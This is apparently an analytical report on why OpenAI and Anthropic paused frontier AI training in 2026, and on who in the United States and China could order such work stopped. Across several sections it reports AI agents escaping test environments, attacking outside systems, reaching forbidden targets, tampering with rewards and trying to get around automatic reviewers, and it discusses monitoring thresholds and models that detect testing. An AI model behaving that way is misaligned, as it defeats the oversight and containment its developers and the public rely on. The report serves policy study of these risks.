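| Testing and research | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use online tools | Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
| Training | Paused RL for two weeks on the latest models intended for release | Paused higher-risk RL tasks for several weeks |
| Longest hold | Largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Some high-risk tasks, still paused on 31 August |
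| What continued | Smaller-scale training and tests | Lower-risk RL |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation, new rules for outside testers |
| Announcement | 18 August | 31 August |

Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to announce a training pause, so Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had not announced one by the start of September. Neither Anthropic nor the first company announced a halt to pre-training.

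OpenAI had a second warning on the night of 6 August, when it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At this level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Many of those workloads were still paused on 18 August.

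Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident had already crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that threshold until it had better controls. It did not confirm the experts' view, and it later called Astra the first model it had classified as Critical.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards in such cases, executives make the final decision to approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. No outsider can veto the decision. Those executives are also responsible for revenue and release dates, much as shuttle managers were responsible for both safety and the schedule.

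Some of the changes should make the next pause faster. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging dangerous activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

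OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. It also wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, but neither company gave a dollar figure for its pause.

### Why did the work resume?

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that it would release the model soon. The danger was as large as OpenAI had feared in August, so the case for release depended on the model's behavior and the safeguards around it.

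OpenAI gave these reasons:

- In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, refused 59%.
- In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time. Astra never did.
- When an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.
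- Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. The perfect scores are also less reassuring because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that he expects this to increase.

To find out what had gone wrong, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This supports Anthropic's view that flawed training tasks were part of the problem, though the company does not think they were the only cause.

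Anthropic resumed most of its RL training before it had finished investigating the incidents. It had built better barriers but did not yet know exactly why its models had misbehaved. NASA, by contrast, knew which joint had failed before it flew the shuttle again. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but did not make the restart depend on the result.

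### From separate pauses to a common one

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Notebookcheck, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organized it. The signers included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with Meta's chief scientist and a cofounder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours.

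Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause." One of the organizers, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of Guidelight, called the companies' own pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

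Pressure for a joint arrangement grew in September. On the 4th, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common framework, in a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). A week later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies.

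On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The essay gave two reasons. AI was now speeding up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what badly behaved models might do once they were more powerful. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

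Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Earlier pauses also raised the question of what people would do with the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use a pause to study these behaviors directly. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

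His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had not joined the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

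The companies agreed to very little. Only Anthropic made a commitment, and only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work, so supporters and opponents could argue about different policies.

### Washington and the antitrust problem

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. David Sacks, who had worked for Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture," an attempt to get rules that protect established companies. The government did accept part of the plan. Amodei said the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed.

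One company could meet Sacks's challenge more easily than several acting together, because American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to any joint pause. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

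Antitrust law is not an obstacle for a centrally mobilized program, because the program has a single owner. It also does not prevent a company from slowing down alone, so it explains the lack of a joint pause better than why the individual pauses were short.

### What an outside evaluator could see

Anthropic soon began working with outside evaluators. In November, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's research was progressing twice as fast as of October, probably because AI was doing more of it (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). The true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

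Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Without such a check, a company could say it was slowing down while moving chips from safety research to new capabilities. METR's public report also had to omit Anthropic's rating of its own progress on fundamental algorithms. Anthropic could therefore see results that its evaluator could not, the reverse of drug trials, where data monitoring committees see results that are hidden from the company.

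### A number to stop at

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit on training that companies could measure. He based it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model gives each possible next fragment of text, or token, a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

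Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. When loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity close to 2. He wants companies to agree not to pass a set limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing than reading their written reasoning.

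Such a limit would give a pause something that most of the 2026 stops lacked, a restart condition announced in advance. The difficulty is comparing companies. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a one in four chance. The loss for the word is 1.39. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, but a model that splits it into two has an average of about 0.69. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as noted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

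Dividing the loss by the number of characters would largely correct for this. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan made this point in the company's reply on 4 December.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more RL, which "may be a more dangerous path." The limit could miss important progress. For example, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came from training after pre-training, which is the stage that perplexity measures.

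A company could also cheat by training an extremely capable model that predicts ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. They still consider the proposal worthwhile, though weaker than other ways to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and wants companies to pause AI research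 as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

### How much did the pauses change?

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in 2026, and Anthropic froze part of its training system that April, when no rival was known to be doing the same. These decisions disprove the strongest claim about competition, that it makes stopping impossible for any AI company. OpenAI acted on the August test results within a day, whereas Soviet officials went ten years without installing the faster reactor shutdown system that their own specialists wanted.

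The pauses were a much weaker test of whether a company would stop for long, because neither company had to give up a product. Both also paused at roughly the same time, which probably reduced the fear of falling behind, as the Soviet halt may have done for Apollo. The pauses may have helped with containment, but they did not noticeably slow the field. Astra was on sale by 11 September, and by METR's estimate Anthropic's research was moving faster than ever in October.

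A pause to repair a specific fault still succeeds if the repair works, even if the schedule barely changes, as with Apollo. The 2026 repairs look substantial as described, but outsiders have too little information to tell how well they work.

Some critics doubted the companies' motives. When Anthropic called in June for a way to slow AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). Gizmodo suggested that the companies were presenting themselves as champions of safety without taking much initiative. Their leaders had reasons to look careful. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. A reputation for safety also attracts employees, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says.

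Self-interest and real caution are compatible, because a company that gains from looking safe may spend more on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which encourages rivals to join both races. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has sometimes accepted short-term disadvantages to do the right thing and sometimes has not.

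On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." As The Rupture Brief noted, their essay named no outside verifier. Unless outsiders can check the claim, it is weaker evidence of caution than a loss they could see.

### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic's finances would probably make a longer pause harder. According to Fortune, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown about 47% from the previous quarter, so Anthropic may be able to pay much sooner, but only if customers keep buying more.

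These commitments are future costs rather than sunk ones. They are closer to the damages Britain feared it would owe for leaving Concorde, except that Anthropic will owe the computing bills whether or not it pauses.

During a short pause in training, a company can use many of its chips to serve customers. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and pausing some training could have eased that shortage. After a year without a better model, though, customers might leave for a competitor while the payments continued.

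Selling shares to the public could add to this pressure. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Some of the delay may have had other causes, but Altman was saying that public shareholders would make caution harder. Anthropic, which needs rapid growth to meet its commitments, went public in November, two months after Amodei's call to slow down.

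## Who could order frontier AI work to stop in the United States and in China?

The US and Chinese governments can both force a company to withdraw an AI model, but neither has publicly ordered a company to stop training one. The United States came closest in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours. China's leaders have halted other technology businesses just as abruptly, and they face fewer legal obstacles.

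### Is either country running a national AI program?

In 2024, Congress's advisory commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons), but Congress has not created it. That goal would leave little room for a pause.

The closest thing to a national program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers with decades of federal research data, train scientific models on that data and use AI to help run experiments. The order provided no money. In December the department announced more than $320 million for the first projects, including shared computing, scientific models and automated laboratories.

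OpenAI alone spent about 15 times that amount on research computing in 2024. Genesis also aims to apply AI to fields such as fusion and materials science, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed up to help. If the government cancelled Genesis, those companies would keep training their leading models.

China's government is more directly involved. It calls its approach the "new whole-nation system." Under the original system, the state mobilized ministries, institutes and the army behind projects such as the atomic bomb, which China first tested in 1964. The new version relies much more on companies. According to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards for testing, safety and ethics. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn the results into products.

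Local governments pay for part of China's AI work, though Johnson considers it a single state-directed project. The city of Beijing helped set up an institute for artificial general intelligence in 2020. Anhui province co-hosted a competition with more than 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved to Anhui.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese AI development as more commercial, based largely on conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Several leaders of AI companies said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models. But DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers, is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its valuation depends partly on the expectation that the state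 will support it, which Kornai called a soft budget constraint.

China's central government does not fully control how much local governments spend. In August 2025, an official at its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, Fortune reported. Officials feared that provinces would duplicate one another's investments, as they had with electric cars. The promise concerned waste rather than danger, but it shows that Beijing is willing to restrain parts of the industry.

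China's effort is therefore closer to a centrally mobilized program than the American one is. But China still has several competing developers and many funders, so an order to one laboratory would not stop the rest.

### How Washington switched off two models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

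The warning came from a partner company, reportedly Amazon, that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the workaround could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

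Few people had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). This made the decision fast, but nobody outside the department had to check the disputed facts.

The government had reasons besides safety to treat Anthropic harshly. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk," which Anthropic was fighting in court. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models of comparable ability. Companies may be less willing to report dangers if they think the government will use the reports against companies it dislikes.

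The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore access for selected partners, then ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The full restriction had lasted less than three weeks.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different kind of release.

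The administration lifted those limits by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light," saying the company did not need permission. That was formally true, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request.

The two interventions also met resistance from Trump's own supporters. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic as a last resort. After the request to OpenAI, he warned that restricting access to American models would undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

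Neither intervention stopped the companies from training new models, but the Anthropic order interfered with research because it covered foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this kind of restriction could keep some researchers from fixing the problem that worries the government.

### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license to export something. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. It had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

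The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak in two places. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its restrictions covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also had to treat letting someone use a model as exporting the model.

American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. For example, an engineer exports a controlled program by giving its source code to a foreign colleague. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover.

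The government could reply that a foreign company with enough of a model's answers could train a copy of it, a method called distillation. But ordinary software already raises a similar problem under export rules. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law was enough.

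The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce ended the order a week later, so the case probably did not settle whether the department could issue another one.

It is unclear whether emergency laws would let a president order a stop. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it exempts "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act mainly helps presidents get companies to produce what the government needs. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither law was written to stop an American company from training a model in the United States that might be dangerous.

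Courts can also block a president during an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Two months is quick for a court, but a training run halted for that long might already have missed most of its schedule.

### Voluntary tests and secret rules

Some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI," a regulator that would approve models as the FDA approves drugs. Trump's June order explicitly ruled this out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead asks companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The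 National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers.

These tests could miss other dangers, such as a model that helps make biological weapons or speeds up AI research. They may also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a check just before release would not have prevented the break-in.

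The White House finalized the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, because companies behave as if they need approval. A secret system lets the government act on classified information, but outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally or what would make it object to a model.

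On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord that included independent audits and safeguards against models getting into systems without permission. Trump also planned a ten-person safety board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

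In December the government and the companies set their first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have until January to meet goals on control standards and board reviews. Auditors could notice dangers that a company has missed or played down. But the accord is not binding, so the government would still need another legal power to stop a company that ignored them.

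### What would Congress let the government stop?

As of early December 2026, none of the three major frontier AI proposals in Congress had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could stop |
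|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Release of any advanced model without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of dangerous models, and overly fast growth in capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development, such as computing power. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

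Most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. A company could complete six three-month training runs in that time.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That would help a company carry out an order to stop, but someone would still need the authority to give one.

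The heads of the leading companies want some form of regulation too. Amodei has called for an agency that can block releases from its first day, while Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Critics worry that only large companies could afford the process.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help these bills, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other bills have none.

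States have tried to fill the gap. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The law does not let California order a shutdown, though the reports could give someone else a reason to act.

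CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. A Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still pass its own shutdown law.

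### China regulates answers more than training

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles registration and had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a technical standard, companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. Many of these questions concern banned political content.

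The regulator can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the rules don't apply to research that a company keeps to itself, so a developer could train a dangerous model without registering it.

Chinese regulators focus on controlling information and pay much less attention to models escaping human control, according to Graylin and colleagues. Developers generally treat safety as complying with the rules. Some Chinese safety institutes are studying loss of control, and a government-backed framework published in September 2025 lists it as a risk, but companies do not have to follow the framework.

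The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, also treats AI as both an opportunity and a risk. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders recommended that the plan spread AI throughout the economy while improving laws and ethical rules for it. They listed AI with biotechnology, nuclear technology and space as fields in which China must strengthen national security. They did not specify in these recommendations what danger would justify slowing AI down.

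China's leaders have acted against profitable companies without waiting for detailed rules. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial technology company Ant Group's public share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due to happen. The following July, the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which destroyed much of a huge industry. The leaders thought these businesses threatened financial stability or placed too heavy a burden on families. They have given AI companies a much more important role in national policy, so they might hesitate longer before stopping them.

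### How a halt would work in each country

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who might notice a danger | Companies, auditors, rivals, the NSA | Companies, regulators, safety institutes |
| Who could decide | President, or the commerce secretary in some cases | Party leaders, or the internet regulator for public services |
| How the order would arrive | Letter or private request to a company | Summons from regulators, or instructions through the party |
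| What could weaken it | Lawsuits, elections, pressure from allies | Local governments, computers abroad |

American officials have more sources of warning than Chinese officials, because companies can expose each other's failures and employees can speak to the press. In China, developers have less computing power to spare for safety tests, and local officials may hesitate to report a problem at a company their superiors favor. Similar failures to report problems delayed action in earlier Chinese and Soviet cases.

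If China's top leaders recognized a danger, they could probably order every major developer to stop on the same day. American officials would need either a separate legal basis for each order or a new law. They could start with a letter, as they did in June, but a company that expected to win in court might not comply for long.

China's local governments could make a halt harder to enforce. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues, and many local governments want shares in AI start-ups. A mayor could do worse on all four measures if a successful developer stopped work. Local officials would be unlikely to defy a direct order from Xi Jinping, but they might let companies continue under another name or describe frontier research as ordinary software development.

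Chinese developers also do much of their frontier training on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. Beijing could order a company to stop using those chips, but it could not send inspectors to a foreign data center without the host country's permission. The United States has more of the relevant companies and hardware within reach of its own courts and police.

Neither government can recall a model whose weights are already public, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy or train it further. DeepSeek plans to keep publishing its models. In July 2026, Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on exporting the country's most capable models, which could reduce future releases. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its vetting system, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon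 and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare small developers the cost of review, but the government may not examine some models until it is too late to withdraw them.

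## Would one national AI project find it easier to pause than several companies?

Merging the leading American AI developers into one national project would make a pause easier to carry out, because a single order would cover all of them. But it could also make the government less willing to give that order. The government would most likely create the project to stay ahead of China, and officials would then see every pause as a threat to that goal.

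No single national AI project exists, since the Genesis Mission leaves frontier training to companies, but the idea has supporters. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counters that people call for central control of every major new technology, always in the name of goals such as safety or jobs.

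Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government could use the Defense Production Act to create a national AI project. It could make companies accept contracts and could direct scarce computing power to the project. Experts disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

### The case for merging

A company that pauses today can fall behind rivals at home as well as abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one list of dangers that require a pause, with no domestic competitor to ignore it.

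*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* opposes a national project but acknowledges two advantages. A later halt would involve fewer developers, and pooling their resources could speed up the project and extend its lead over other countries. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that lead central to his case for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead to make AI safe.

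Soft budget constraints are a reason for doubt, because a government that owns the only project can always afford to continue it.

### The case against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against a merger. China might respond by centralizing its own developers, so the American lead could stay the same or shrink. China might also try harder to steal the project's models or slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project.

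Even if the lead grew, leaders might find it harder to use it for a pause. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would have trouble explaining why it was letting China catch up.

Forethought also thinks regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them. Competition has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Events in 2026 partly support this, since Anthropic found its own security incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. But Congress has not passed a law that would restrain the companies, so well-regulated competition remains hypothetical.

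Forethought mainly objects that a merger would concentrate power. One project working closely with the president would control the most capable AI, and few people outside it would have the expertise to notice abuses. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country. The project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. Forethought says it is very uncertain about its conclusion, and thinks how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

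### How competition reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Cutting precautions therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

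Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore lets the leader win as long as

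s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can take precautions up to this limit without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 1, its safety is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The risk falls with a larger lead and rises with more hostility.

The table applies the model's formulas to two and five teams, with hostility set to 1 and μ set to 2. A μ of 2 means that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

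| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the leader usually has a closer rival. The danger also grows when teams know each other's progress, because a team that is only slightly behind then has a clear reason to cut corners. But Armstrong and his coauthors point out that secrecy can prevent the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

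These figures seem to favor a merger, but China would still be in the race, and *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* warns that government control could make the race more hostile. Suppose three teams with hostility of 0.5 know each other's capabilities. If two merge, the chance of disaster falls from 32% to 23%. If the merger also raises hostility to 1, the chance rises to 42% instead.

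Extra teams can even reduce the danger when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

The model leaves out pauses, regulation and anything the teams learn as they work. It also implies that a team with no rivals would take every precaution. NASA had no domestic rival when it launched Challenger, so the model overstates how cautious a single project would be.

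### How long could the leader pause?

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American developer is one month ahead of its nearest domestic rival and three to seven months ahead of foreign ones. The table shows how long the leader could pause or slow down before someone caught up. Except in the last row, rivals keep working at their current speed.

| What happens | Time before someone catches up |
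|---|---|
| The leader pauses alone | 1 month |
| All American developers pause | 3 to 7 months |
| All American developers work at half speed | 6 to 14 months |
| All American developers pause and foreign ones work 50% faster | 2 to about 5 months |

A one-month lead is long enough for a pause like OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in 2026. Even a seven-month lead is much shorter than the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, or the 20 to 32 months NASA needed after its accidents.

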